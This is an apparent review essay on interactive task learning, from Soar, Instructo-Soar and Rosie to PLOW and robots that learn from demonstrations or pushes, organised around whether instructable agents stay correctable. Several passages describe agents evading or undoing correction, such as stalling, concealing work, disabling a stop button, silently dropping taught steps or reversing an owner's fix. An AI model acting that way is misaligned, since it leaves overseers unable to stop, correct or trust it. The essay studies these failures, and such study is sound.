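# Lessons from interactive task learning for keeping instructable AI agents correctable

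## Agents that learn tasks from a teacher, and what correctable means

Interactive task learning (ITL) is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies robots and software agents that learn new tasks from a human teacher. The teacher may explain the task in words, demonstrate it, or correct the agent while it tries. Typical examples are a household robot that learns from its owner how to lay the table and a program that learns from an office worker how to collect a researcher's publications from the web.

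Since the 1970s, people have tried to build agents that learn tasks from a teacher. Designers have always had to decide when the agent should ask the teacher something, whether the teacher can interrupt it while it is working, and what happens to a task it has already learned if the teacher turns out to want something else. Agents built on large pretrained models also take their instructions in ordinary language, and their designers now face the same decisions with far more capable machines.

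The usual definition of interactive task learning (ITL) comes from *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017), which reports on a 2014 workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. An ITL agent tries to learn what a task is, as well as how to do it better, through natural interaction with a human teacher. Most machine learning systems learn only how to do a task better. For example, in a chess simulator that lists the legal moves at every turn, an agent can play a legal game by picking at random. It may become strong with practice, but it will never acquire a description of chess that it could pass on to anyone. To play on a physical board, the agent has to know how to set up the pieces, when it may castle and what ends the game.

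The agent also has to learn from very few examples while it attempts the task. A teacher supplies little data and has limited patience, so each instruction must be usable as soon as the agent hears it. Laird and colleagues therefore did not expect deep learning or reinforcement learning to be the field's core methods. That judgement now looks dated, because a pretrained model can pick up many tasks from a paragraph of instructions, although most of what it needs comes from its earlier training rather than from the teacher.

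The boundaries of the field are less clear. In *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, Wray, Taatgen and colleagues count something as a task if it has a goal, takes several steps, lasts minutes to hours, and can be explained or shown by a person. Surfing meets this definition, but daydreaming and earning a degree don't. They also exclude one-way teaching, such as an instructional video, because they define interaction as an exchange. Some of them would also require that the teacher be trying to speed up the learning, though they acknowledge that colleagues disagree. The exchange is the part of the definition that matters for correction, because a video can't answer questions or notice mistakes.

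### Goals, operators and impasses

Many ITL agents run on a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories, decision procedures and learning mechanisms that people can use to build many different agents. One of the oldest is Soar, which dates from the early 1980s. Its vocabulary is useful well beyond Soar, and a toy problem from the manual is enough to explain it.

Three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table. The agent has to stack them into a tower, with C at the bottom, then B, then A. An operator is a candidate action, and here each operator moves one block. At the start there are six operators, because each block can be moved onto either of the other two. Some of the agent's rules propose operators and others compare them, for instance by preferring "B onto C" to "A onto B". A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to select one operator.

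Now suppose that the agent has no rules for comparing the six moves. Its knowledge does not settle what to do next, and Soar registers an impasse. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes three ways this can happen:

- No rule proposes any operator.
- Rules propose several operators, and the preferences among them are missing or in conflict.
- The agent has selected an operator but makes no progress with it, usually because it does not know how to carry it out. An agent told to "store" the blocks, with no idea what storing involves, would end up here.

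Soar responds by opening a substate, a subproblem whose goal is to resolve the impasse. There the agent can plan ahead, search its memory or turn to the outside world, perhaps by asking the teacher. A learning mechanism called chunking can then convert the answer into a new rule, so the agent does not get stuck in the same place again.

An impasse is only a rough sign that the agent needs help. One can occur because an operator stays selected while a robot's arm is still moving, in which case the agent should wait. The opposite error, where the agent needs help but no impasse occurs, matters more for correction. In the manual's version of the blocks problem, the program treats the six opening moves as equally acceptable, so Soar picks one at random and no impasse occurs. A bad first move does almost no harm with toy blocks, but in a real kitchen the same programming choice would produce an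 agent that guesses when it could have asked.

### From the Advice Taker to Rosie

The idea of a machine that people instruct by talking to it is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, whose behaviour people could improve "merely by making statements to it". They would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked. McCarthy reasoned that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. However, the proposal concerned advice about tasks the program already had, not new ones.

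*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU, a program that carried out English commands in a simulated world of toy blocks. SHRDLU asked for clarification when context and its knowledge of the blocks did not settle what a sentence meant. In the sample dialogue in *Winograd's SHRDLU*, the user tells it to grasp "the pyramid" when there are three. The program replies that it does not understand which one the user means, and does nothing. A moment later, it states its assumption about what the word "it" refers to. Asking the user to clarify by saying what is unclear, and stating an assumption, are still two of the main options for an agent with an ambiguous instruction. SHRDLU could learn definitions of new concepts, but it too could not learn a new task.

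The Instructable Production System, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University started in 1975, had this aim. According to Rychener, Forgy and colleagues (1977), in *Problems in Building an Instructable Production System*, it was to begin with about 200 rules and grow through instruction alone, in a simulated workshop that makes goods from raw materials. Rychener and Newell (1977), in *An Instructable Production System*, wanted the teacher to be able to interrupt at any time to correct or question the system. They argued that a teacher who cannot see inside the system cannot plan complete instructions in advance, and so should give rough ones, watch closely, and step in when something needs refining. This argument applies just as well to a neural network. The project failed, and Laird and colleagues think this was largely because it had no general way of representing a task.

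*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, an agent built on Soar that learned block-moving and button-pushing tasks in a simulated robot world. It asked for instruction whenever it reached an impasse. Its successor Rosie, also a Soar agent, worked on real robots and had learned 17 simple games and puzzles by the time of the 2017 article. *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, by Laird, Mohan and colleagues, later reported that Rosie had learned over forty, as well as errands such as fetching and delivering objects.

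Other groups combined language with demonstration. *Demonstration of PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that learned web tasks from a single demonstration with a running commentary. In one example, a user teaches PLOW to find an author's publications. PLOW highlights what it takes to be the article titles, the user says "This is wrong" and points out another correct title, and PLOW works out the whole set again. When the user clicks through to the next page of results, PLOW asks when to stop searching. In an independent evaluation, 16 people tried PLOW and three rival systems on ten new problems. PLOW's learned tasks got the highest average score, and people chose it in more than half of 55 trials. Because they chose both the problem and the system, the preference is easier to interpret than the scores.

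Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University uses a robot architecture called DIARC. Its teacher instead states when an action applies ("you are at a closed door"), what to do ("you push it one meter") and what will result ("you will be in the room"). Laird and colleagues pointed out that the early version could learn single actions this way but not a new goal to achieve on its own. *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning* reports that two different robots learned objects and actions from single spoken instructions.

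In a parallel line of work, robots learn mainly by demonstration. The teacher performs the task in front of the robot, steers it with a joystick, or moves its arm by hand. Demonstration suits movements that are hard to put into words, but it is poor at showing which details don't matter, as Chai, Cakmak and Sidner explain in *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*. Any one demonstration shows the steps in a particular order, and the robot may need several more to learn that the order doesn't matter, whereas a teacher who can talk to it can just say "in any order".

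### Instructing a foundation-model agent

In a foundation-model agent, a large pretrained model decides how to use tools or control a robot. The agent usually runs in a loop. Software gives the model the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The model outputs the next action, such as a search, a click, a command or a message to the user. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and runs the model again.

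In 2026 the user of such an agent typically types or speaks a request, perhaps attaches files, and leaves the agent to work. The software often also loads standing instructions at the start of a session, some from the company that deploys the agent and some from the user. Depending on the product, the user may have to approve certain actions, and may be able to send messages or press a stop button while the agent works. Little of this resembles a lesson, but a user who writes "always save the report as a PDF" in a preferences file has taught the agent part of a task, and may later want to change it.

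The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that after Soar's decision cycle tries to select an operator, Soar either applies the operator or enters a substate created by an impasse. A pretrained model has no built-in branch like this. It always produces some output, and whether that output is a question to the user depends on its training, its instructions and any checks the surrounding software adds.

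### Four tests of a correctable agent

An agent is correctable if it passes four tests:

1. It asks when its instructions leave the task open.
2. It stops when told to, in the middle of an action if necessary.
3. It changes a task it has already learned when told to, and acts on the new version from then on.
4. It does nothing to prevent any of this, for example by stalling, concealing what it is doing or disabling the stop button.

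An obedient agent does whatever the teacher says, but that does not make it correctable if the teacher cannot interrupt it. Instructo-Soar, for example, accepted any command it could understand, known or unknown, but only when it had asked for one. Huffman and Laird acknowledged this limit and explained that an unrequested instruction can alter the knowledge the agent is reasoning with at that moment. No instructable system of the time fully handled this problem.

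Instructo-Soar asked for help only at impasses, and impasses become rarer as an agent learns. Huffman and Laird reasonably count this as an advantage, since the agent needs less help. But it also gives the teacher fewer chances to correct the agent, which can learn to do a version of the task that nobody wanted, and do it well. Switching off the computer would end the run without telling the agent what was wrong.

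Conversely, an agent can refuse a task and still be correctable. Chai and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that does not know what "grind the onion" means, asks, and learns to do it with a blender. Suppose its owner now tells it to run the blender with a fork inside, and it refuses and explains why. It has disobeyed, but it remains correctable if it switches the blender off the moment the owner says stop, grinds more coarsely next time when told to, and does not interfere when the people responsible for it revise the rule behind the refusal. It is harder to decide what a correctable agent should do when the correction itself is dangerous, such as an order to grind with the lid off from now on. It seems sensible to let the agent refuse to grind that way, provided that it will still stop grinding the old way.

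In the alignment literature, an agent is corrigible if it does not resist correction, modification or shutdown by those responsible for it, even when resisting would better serve its current goals. A corrigible agent could still be very hard to correct, for example if it never asks questions and only a programmer can change what it has learned. In another respect, corrigibility demands more than correctability, because it covers what the agent would do if resisting served its goals. Instructo-Soar did nothing to prevent correction, presumably because it did not represent correction as something it could prevent. A thermostat passes the fourth test for the same reason. Neither example is much evidence about how an agent would behave if it could foresee its own shutdown and plan around it.

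The founding paper of ITL barely discusses resistance. Laird and colleagues list eight desiderata, which cover general, effective and efficient learning, good performance once the agent has learned, and interaction that is easy on the teacher. The one that bears directly on correction is that the agent should be robust to errors in its instructions, perhaps by checking an instruction in simulation first, or by trying it out and letting the teacher correct it. Another works against this, because the agent should also keep its interactions few and avoid questions with obvious answers.

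Safety comes up separately, among requirements that depend on how the agent is used. The concern there is a malicious teacher, as with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that members of the public manipulated. The agent is also expected to know when to interrupt a low-priority task for a more urgent one, but none of the eight requires that the teacher be able to stop the agent.

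## How a spoken instruction becomes a stored task

Suppose a teacher says "Pick up the red block" and then talks an agent through the movements. If the agent only memorised and repeated them, it would fail once somebody moved the block. Instructo-Soar, the 1995 agent that asked for instruction at impasses, could work out from one lesson which details mattered and then pick up other objects. How it did this affects what a teacher can check before the agent stores a task and what the teacher can change afterwards.

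Huffman and Laird illustrate the difficulty with an office door. A teacher who wants the door held open tells the agent to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. The object has to be heavy enough to hold the door, say over five pounds, but the teacher never mentioned weight. It doesn't have to be red or a block, yet an agent that memorises the lesson will look for a red block every time.

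### A lesson in picking up a block

Instructo-Soar controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. It had complete, error-free information about the room. It could already move to a table, open and close its hand, and move its arm, but it had no operator for "pick up".

When the teacher gives the command, the agent creates a new operator labeled new-op14. It assumes that the operator applies to one object because the command mentioned only one. This shortcut would fail for a more complicated command, such as one to move some dynamite while keeping it far from the heater.

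The agent then selects new-op14, does not know how to carry it out, and reaches an impasse. It asks the teacher what to do. The teacher tells it to move to the yellow table, which it does, and then to move its arm above the red block. The agent knows how to do this only when its arm is raised, and the arm is down, so it reaches a second impasse within the first and asks again. The teacher says "Move up", and then tells it to move its arm down, close its hand, and move its arm up.

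Teachers can nest one lesson inside another wherever they like. Huffman and Laird calculated that there are over 100 sequences of instructions for teaching a procedure with six basic actions, and over 400 for one with seven.

During the lesson, the agent records each instruction by rote. For example, it records that the first instruction for picking up this red block was to move to this yellow table. It does not try to generalise yet, because it cannot explain why a step helps until it knows the goal of picking something up.

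The teacher ends the lesson by saying "The operator is finished". The agent compares the room with how it was when the command came, and guesses that every change is part of the goal. The robot is now at a table and holding the block, and its hand and the block are in the air. This guess can include too much, since being at a table probably has nothing to do with picking things up. It can also leave out things that matter but never changed, such as the colours of the blocks if the task had been to build a toy stoplight. The agent therefore shows its list of end conditions to the teacher, who can add or delete conditions before approving it.

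Now that the agent has a goal, it can go back over the lesson. It recalls the starting situation, imagines following the first instruction, and keeps imagining forward, using what it knows about the effects of its actions. If the imagined run reaches the approved end conditions, the agent has an explanation of why the instruction helped. It keeps the features of the situation that the explanation depended on and drops the others. "Move to the yellow table" turns into roughly this rule:

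*If the goal is to pick up a small object, the object is on a table, and the hand is open, then consider moving to that table.*

The stored task no longer includes the colour of the table. The agent has added the size of the object, which the teacher never mentioned, because it already knew that its hand could grasp only small things.

Once the agent has a rule like this for every step, it can pick up a green block without another lesson. It can also start halfway through the task, or react if another robot takes the block, because each rule depends on the current situation. The rote record worked only from the original starting point.

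### Chunking

Chunking creates these rules from the agent's reasoning in a substate. When that reasoning produces a result, Soar identifies the facts the result depended on. Those that were in working memory before the substate opened become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025, *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, which first appeared in 2012). The agent can use the rule immediately.

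In the block lesson, the reasoning is the imagined run that ends with the block in the air. The object's size and the table's colour were both in working memory before the run, but only the size became a condition, because the run depended on the size and not on the colour.

Chunking compiles whatever reasoning the agent did, including bad reasoning. Huffman and Laird tested this by deleting some of the agent's knowledge before a lesson. It still knew that closing its hand would leave the hand closed, but not that closing the hand around a block would mean holding the block. In the imagined run the block stayed on the table, so the explanation failed. The agent then used rules of thumb to guess which conditions mattered, and asked the teacher to check its guesses. If the teacher accepted them, the new rule was too narrow because it covered only blocks, and too broad because it included blocks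 too big to grasp.

An agent that cannot explain an instruction can put the explanation off, as in the first run through the block lesson, ask the teacher to explain further, or sometimes guess the one fact it is missing. For instance, the teacher says "To turn on the light, push the red button", and the agent doesn't know that the button is connected to the light. The sentence strongly suggests that it is, so the agent guesses that pushing the button turns the light on and asks the teacher whether that is right. It then proposes as conditions that the light is off and that the light and the button are on the same table, but it misses the fact that only the red button works. Unless the teacher adds "The button must be red", the agent will store the false belief that every button on the table turns on the light.

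Instructo-Soar asked the teacher to approve nearly all its guesses. Huffman and Laird noticed that human students ask for approval far less, since they jump to conclusions and revise them later, and wanted their next agents to do the same. This would make lessons less tedious, but Instructo-Soar could not yet revise its conclusions, so its requests for approval were the teacher's best chance to catch a mistake before it became a rule.

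### How well Instructo-Soar learned

Huffman and Laird compared two ways of scheduling the agent's review of a lesson. They measured time in decision cycles, where one cycle is one round of Soar's procedure for choosing and applying an operator. Each cycle took about 35 milliseconds on their computer.

Under the first strategy, the agent reviews the whole lesson as soon as it ends. For "pick up", the review took 304 decision cycles, or about 11 seconds, during which the robot neither moved nor asked anything. It could then pick up other objects straight away. Under the second strategy, the agent waits until the teacher next asks for the same task from the same starting point. It then takes each instruction in turn, recalling it, trying to explain it, and carrying it out. The longest pause fell to 75 cycles, or about two seconds, although total review time was almost the same, at 294 cycles.

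The second strategy takes more repetitions because the agent can generalise only one step each time it performs the task. It has to start with the last step, the only one that leads directly to the goal, and work backwards. The researchers tested this by teaching the robot to move one block to the left of another. When they taught the task as a flat list of nine steps, the robot needed nine executions to generalise all of it. When they divided it into smaller tasks of at most three steps each, the robot needed only six, even though the lesson now contained 13 instructions.

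This is close to what one would expect. A flat lesson with N steps needs N executions. If the teacher arranges the steps in H levels, with the same number of steps in every part, the lesson needs only H times the H-th root of N. For nine steps on two levels, that is 2 × 3 = 6. The hierarchy in the experiment was less regular than the formula requires, so the exact match is partly luck.

The slower strategy also gives small errors in the agent's knowledge less chance to build up, because each imagined run starts from the real state of the room. But the task remains part rote and part general for several repetitions, and a teacher who watches the robot succeed would have trouble telling which parts are rote.

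All these results come from a few tasks in a small simulated room. Huffman and Laird also ran a longer scenario with 100 instructions, which used 17 of the 18 abilities they had identified in the agent. The scenario produced about 4,700 new rules, or about 47 per instruction.

They then graded the agent against 11 requirements that they had drawn up themselves for flexible instruction. By their count it met seven of them, five fully and two partly:

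| Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|
| Learns general rules from specific cases | Yes |
| Learns fast, with one lesson per procedure | Yes |
| Makes full use of what it already knows | Yes |
| Adds to its knowledge while it works | Yes |
| Can learn every type of knowledge it uses | Yes |
| Accepts any relevant information at any point | Partly: any command, but not other information |
| Handles both actual and hypothetical situations | Partly: a hypothetical can last only one sentence |
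| Understands everything in an instruction that it could represent | No |
| Lets either side start an exchange | No |
| Copes with incorrect knowledge | No |
| Combines instruction with other ways of learning | No |

The score is respectable for a first prototype, but it doesn't show which requirements the agent failed. The teacher could not interrupt to say "No! Don't push that button!", and the agent could not recover from learning something false, although Huffman and a colleague began to address both problems in a version from the same year. An agent can therefore meet seven of these 11 requirements and still fail two of the four tests of a correctable agent, because it doesn't stop when told to and can't change what it has learned.

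### Rosie asks for the goal first

Instructo-Soar had to infer a task's goal from what had changed by the end, but its successor, Rosie, starts by asking the teacher for the goal. Mohan and Laird's *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* describes a 2014 version of Rosie that took typed instructions from teachers and controlled a robot arm on a tabletop. Foam blocks represented kitchen objects, and marked areas represented a pantry, a stove and a garbage bin.

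When the teacher types "Store the red cylinder", Rosie asks what the goal is. The teacher answers that the cylinder is in the pantry and the pantry is closed. Rosie constructs a hypothetical situation in which this is true and checks that it satisfies the goal. Chunking turns that check into a rule for recognising when the task is complete. Rosie asks for an action only after this, and the teacher tells it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there, and close the pantry.

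Afterwards Rosie retrieves the episode from memory and works out why each action helped. One resulting rule is that Rosie should close the pantry if it is open and the object is inside. Mohan and Laird contrast this with Instructo-Soar, which they say needed as many instructed executions as the task had actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because Instructo-Soar's first review strategy also generalised a whole task after one lesson. Even its slower strategy relied on remembered instructions, so the teacher did not have to repeat them.

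Because Rosie has the goal in advance, it can also look for its own solution. It searches a fixed number of actions ahead and asks the teacher only if it finds nothing. When Mohan and Laird switched the search off, the teacher had to supply the actions for "store". When they let Rosie search four actions ahead, it found the solution without asking what to do, but spent much longer computing. Such a search saves the teacher work but also reduces the teacher's influence over how the agent does the job.

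Rosie uses the teacher's wording to decide which parts of a task can vary. Later commands can replace the objects named in the original command, but objects named only in the goal stay fixed. After one lesson in storing an object in the pantry, Rosie can store any object, but always in the pantry. It cannot learn that eggs go in one place and rice in another, because it has no way to record that the destination depends on the object.

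In the main experiment, Mohan and Laird taught a simulated Rosie five tasks from randomly chosen starting situations, with the search switched off. One of them, "place", can take 128 forms, depending on the objects and positions in the command. After six episodes, Rosie needed only one exchange per episode, presumably the command itself. Knowing "place" also made later tasks such as "store" and "cook" quicker to teach.

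An earlier evaluation by the company Soar Technology deliberately included useless steps in the lessons. Mohan and colleagues report that Rosie needed an average of 1.26 examples per type of command, and then correctly carried out every new command in the test. Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016) explain how Rosie handles useless steps in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*. If a teacher has the robot put a cylinder in the pantry, take it out again and put it in the garbage, Rosie learns to put it straight in the garbage, because the detour didn't help achieve the goal.

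That is usually what the teacher would want, but the detour might have had a purpose that the stated goal left out. If the cylinder were a jar, for example, the teacher might have wanted the robot to rinse it on the way to the recycling. Rosie would drop the rinsing for the same reason, without telling anyone. An agent that learns this way treats the stated goal as authoritative and the demonstrated steps only as evidence about how to reach it.

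Rosie later learned 55 games and puzzles, from Tic-Tac-Toe to Sokoban, according to a 2019 report by Laird and colleagues to the US Air Force. They also taught it 40 games in 1,000 different random orders, and it learned every game correctly in every order. Concepts carried over between games, so Killer Sudoku took less than a third as many words to teach at the end of a sequence as at the beginning. A script gave the instructions in these experiments, so they tested learning from good instructions. Human teachers make mistakes, and Rosie treated every instruction as correct.

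### Tasks with no goal to reach

Some tasks do not aim at any final state. A robot that patrols a building ends up where it began, and the world looks the same as before. Other tasks have a goal, but the agent does not understand how the steps achieve it. Most people who use a microwave don't understand how it heats food, but they can still use it by following the instructions.

In *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, Mininger and Laird (2018) extended Rosie to handle both kinds of task by letting it store a task as an ordered list of subgoals. A subgoal can be a state of the world, such as "the package is in David's hands", or an instruction to perform a step.

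After a lesson, Rosie goes through the steps from last to first and tries to explain how each one leads to the goal. If it succeeds, it learns a flexible rule, as before. If it fails, or if there is no goal, it adds "perform this step" to the front of a list of steps to carry out. Rosie therefore stores a goal and a set of rules when it can explain every step, and a fixed sequence of steps when it can explain none.

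Two tasks in a simulated office illustrate this. In the first, a teacher shows Rosie how to lead a tour, which consists of going to the main office, announcing it, going to the copy room, and announcing that. Rosie has no goal for the task, so it stores the four steps and later repeats them in order.

In the second example, the teacher asks Rosie to deliver a package to David. Rosie could normally plan this itself, but Mininger and Laird had removed its knowledge that picking something up results in holding it, so its search fails and it asks for help. The teacher tells it to pick up the package, and Rosie then works out that it should find David and give him the package. It stores the first step as a fixed instruction and the rest as rules for reaching the goal.

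The fixed step still leaves some flexibility. If someone later asks Rosie to deliver a soda to Bethany and there is no soda in the room, Rosie cannot perform the first step. It treats this as a new problem, works out that it must first find a soda, and does so without asking. Rosie learned each task from a single example, but the reported cases are worked examples rather than trials with success rates. Rosie could not learn loops or conditions, such as what to do if David is out.

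### Recovering from a disturbance, and checking a task

How an agent stores a task affects what happens after an interruption. Laird and colleagues point out that an agent that has only a procedure can only follow it, and recovers poorly from interruptions and mistakes because it does not know why it is performing each action. Suppose someone stops a robot halfway through storing a jar and leaves the pantry open. A robot following a list of steps may try to open the pantry again or lose its place. Rosie's rules depend on where the jar is and whether the pantry is open, so it can continue from the current state. In tests by Mohan and colleagues, it skipped the opening step when the pantry was already open.

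This makes it safer to interrupt the agent, since stopping it does not ruin the task. However, the same flexibility can work against a teacher who tries to correct the agent by moving objects. If the owner takes the jar out of the pantry because it belongs in the fridge, and Rosie is still carrying out the "store" task, its rules will lead it to put the jar back, as they would after any other disturbance. The owner has to change the goal, or at least tell Rosie to stop.

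A list of steps is easier to check than a goal, which is shorter but leaves open how the agent will reach it. Anyone who reads the four steps of the office tour knows what the robot will do and can see which step is wrong. Mininger and Laird also say that procedures are often straightforward to correct or extend, although they admit that their agent did not yet let the teacher do either.

A learned task is stored as a collection of separate rules, which are awkward to discuss. Instructo-Soar could learn to pick up a metal block either with its hand or with the magnet. A teacher who preferred the hand had to say so again at each step, because the agent stored no single thing that corresponded to "the hand method". Rosie's developers later built displays of what it had learned, but only someone familiar with its internal representations could read them.

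PLOW, the assistant that learns web tasks from a demonstration with commentary, comes closer to something an office worker could check, because it writes out the procedure in English next to the browser during the lesson (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007, *PLOW*). It uses small clues in the commentary to decide what can vary. If the user offers to show it how to find hotels near "an address", PLOW treats the address as something that will change each time, and it takes a later mention of "the zip code" to mean the zip code of that address. If the user says "hotels" while typing it into a search box, PLOW treats the word as fixed.

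In the evaluation where users preferred PLOW to its rivals, the tasks it learned scored an average of 2.82 out of 4 on questions its developers had prepared for and 2.2 on new ones. Using whichever systems they chose, users taught an average of only just over three new tasks each in a full working day. Allen and colleagues attributed this partly to unreliable software and partly to the difficulty of confirming, during a lesson, what the system had understood. They hoped better displays would solve the second problem, since writing the steps out in English evidently had not.

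## How demonstrations and feedback become a stored task

A teacher who explains a task in words usually mentions what matters, and both PLOW and Rosie used the wording to decide what could vary. A demonstration contains far more detail but much less guidance. The agent sees where the teacher's hand went, how fast it moved, which cloth it held and where the cloth ended up, and has to work out which of these details are part of the task.

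### Two goals that fit one demonstration

In *Task Instruction*, Shah, Gluck and colleagues imagine a person teaching a humanoid robot to clean a window. The teacher sprays the glass, wipes it with a cloth in straight lines from top to bottom, and puts the cloth on the windowsill. The robot knows that the path of a movement and its end point can both matter, but not which matters here. Its hand can't grip the cloth, so the teacher gives it a sponge. The robot copies the positions but leaves out the wiping. It touches the sponge to the glass, takes it away, and sets it down exactly where the cloth had been.

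The teacher shows the movement again. This time the robot wipes up and down a few times and says it has finished, so the teacher has to add that it should repeat the movements until no cleaner is left on the glass.

Before that last remark, at least two goals fit what the robot had seen, "make these strokes" and "leave no cleaner on the glass". Suppose the teacher's window took four strokes to dry. Both goals would still fit if the teacher cleaned the same window ten more times. On a window twice as wide, a robot with the first goal would make four strokes and leave half the glass wet, while a robot with the second would make about eight. Only a situation where the two goals require different actions can distinguish them, and the teacher may not think to provide one.

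### Cues and practice runs

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration, Generalization and Practice in Human-Robot Domains* (Nicolescu, 2003) combined demonstrations with a few simple cues and supervised practice. The robot, a wheeled machine with a camera and a gripper, followed its teacher around a room of coloured cylinders. It already had behaviours for approaching a target, picking up a box and dropping it, each with a test for whether its goal had been achieved. During a lesson it ran only these tests. Whenever one came out true, the robot recorded that behaviour as a step, and it stored the steps with their required order.

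A robot that learns this way can store irrelevant steps. If the teacher walks past an orange cylinder on the way to a green one, the robot records a visit to both. The teacher could therefore signal "HERE" at the moments that mattered, and the robot ignored what it had recorded at other times. In ten lessons in a room with distracting targets, the robot always learned the right steps in the right order, and it performed the task correctly after nine of them. After the other lesson, it went around a pair of targets instead of between them because it had stored a wrong distance or angle.

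Newcomers found this harder. Two people who had never worked with the robot read a manual and then each taught it one task five times. One succeeded once and the other three times. Some failures happened because the camera confused colours. Others happened because it is difficult to give good cues without knowing what the learner has noticed, and the teachers misjudged when the robot could see a target.

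Extra demonstrations helped only partly. Nicolescu gave the robot three deliberately inconsistent lessons in the same delivery task, and it merged them by finding the longest sequence of steps they had in common. This removed several irrelevant steps, but also a necessary visit to a light orange target, because that visit came at different stages in the lessons.

Practice runs fixed this. The robot performed the task while the teacher watched and corrected it with three commands:

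- "BAD" deletes the step the robot is performing, or one it finished within the last ten seconds.
- "COME" makes the robot follow the teacher, who demonstrates the missing steps.
- "GO" ends the demonstration and sends the robot back to the rest of the task.

When the robot skipped the light orange target, the teacher said "COME", led it there, and said "GO". In a second test, the teacher used one practice run to correct three mistakes left over from a single demonstration. The robot then performed both tasks correctly. Two successes with an experienced teacher are weak evidence, but the teacher could change the task without knowing how the robot stored it, which Instructo-Soar's teacher couldn't do.

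"BAD" can be as ambiguous as a demonstration. Suppose the robot should visit pink, yellow and green, but it goes straight from pink to green. It may have learned "pink, green, yellow, green", with one visit too many, or it may have learned "pink, green" and missed yellow. The teacher can't tell which from that one move, and in the second case "BAD" deletes a visit that the robot needs. Nicolescu recommends letting the run finish and correcting the robot on the next one. That is good advice when the robot is moving among coloured cylinders, but near a staircase the teacher would have to act at once. This is a reason to have separate commands for "stop" and "this step doesn't belong in the task".

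### Demonstrations that change a stored task

A teacher can correct a robot without naming the error by showing it what it should have done. The robot then has to work out what to change. *Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (Gutierrez, Short and colleagues, 2018) defines a corrective demonstration as a partial demonstration given at or near the point where the robot fails. For example, if a robot has learned to pour from an open pitcher and encounters one with a closed lid, the teacher moves the robot's arm to remove the lid and then pour.

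The robot has to decide which part of this is new. Gutierrez, Chu and colleagues, in *Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations*, store a task as a graph. Each node is a short action with conditions for starting and ending, and arrows show which action can follow which. A correction can adjust an existing node, add a node, add an arrow, or do some combination of these. Their algorithm builds several candidate graphs, fits each one to the old and new demonstrations together, and compares them with a standard score, the Akaike information criterion:

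AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters in the model and L is the probability it gives to the demonstrations. Lower scores are better. Each extra parameter adds two points, so a more complicated graph scores better only if it makes the demonstrations more probable by enough to offset those points.

This worked well in a simulated sorting game. One agent could sort red blocks only from the left half of the table, and a person showed it how to sort one from the right half. Widening the conditions of its existing action scored about −10,874, and adding a second sorting action scored about −8,153. The algorithm chose the lower-scoring option and widened the existing action, which is presumably what the person meant.

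The results on a real arm were much worse. The researchers recorded five demonstrations with the lid closed, then trimmed the start of each to make five that begin with the lid open. From these they built 25 test cases, each with four open-lid demonstrations as the original lesson and four closed-lid ones as corrections. The algorithm's graph was correct in four cases, partly correct in nine, and incorrect in 12.

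All four correct graphs came from the five cases in which the original lesson and the correction used the same recordings. In the other 20, where one recording differed, the algorithm never got the graph completely right because it treated small variations in the arm's movement as new steps. Those 20 cases matter more in practice, because a real teacher never repeats a movement exactly. A lesson about a lid should not change the pouring steps, but here it often did. Gutierrez, Short and colleagues later proposed updating only the actions that apply in the current situation. This should be faster and might also limit unintended changes, but they had not yet tested it with users. Spoken edits to a stored skill avoid part of the problem when the teacher can name the step to change.

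### Pushes as evidence about the objective

Many robot arms treat a person's push as a disturbance to undo, as Rosie would treat a jar moved mid-task. They give way while the person is pushing, then return to their original path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argue that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what the robot should be doing.

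Their example is a robot that carries a mug too high above a table. The robot scores possible paths by adding up features, such as height or distance from a person, each multiplied by a weight. It does not know the right weights. When someone pushes the arm down, the robot estimates the path that the person wanted by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then updates the weights:

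θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(wanted path) − Φ(planned path)]

θ stands for the weights, Φ for the total of each feature along a path, and α for how strongly the robot reacts. Suppose the weight on height is 0, α is 0.1, and the heights along the path add up to 10 as planned and 6 after the push. The new weight is 0 + 0.1 × (6 − 10) = −0.4. Height now counts against a path, so the robot plans a lower one and keeps to it after the person lets go.

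The rule follows from the assumption that people are more likely to push towards paths that score well under the true weights and take little effort to reach. Working out everything this implies about the weights would take too long while the arm is moving. The researchers therefore keep only the best estimate of the weights and use an approximation that reduces the calculation to the rule above.

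Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method. The robot carried a cup, and participants had to make it keep the cup upright, near the table, or away from a laptop. They tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that returned to its original path. With the learning robot, they used less force, spent less time pushing, and got paths closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale for whether the robot understood what they wanted, they gave the learning robot 5.1 on average and the other 1.7. They did not find the learning robot any easier to predict, though, and one participant said it seemed to "fall into another mode".

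The study gave the robot a large advantage because the robot considered only two features, its speed and the one participants had been told to correct. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks involve more features, and that the robot would have to work out which one a push was meant to correct.

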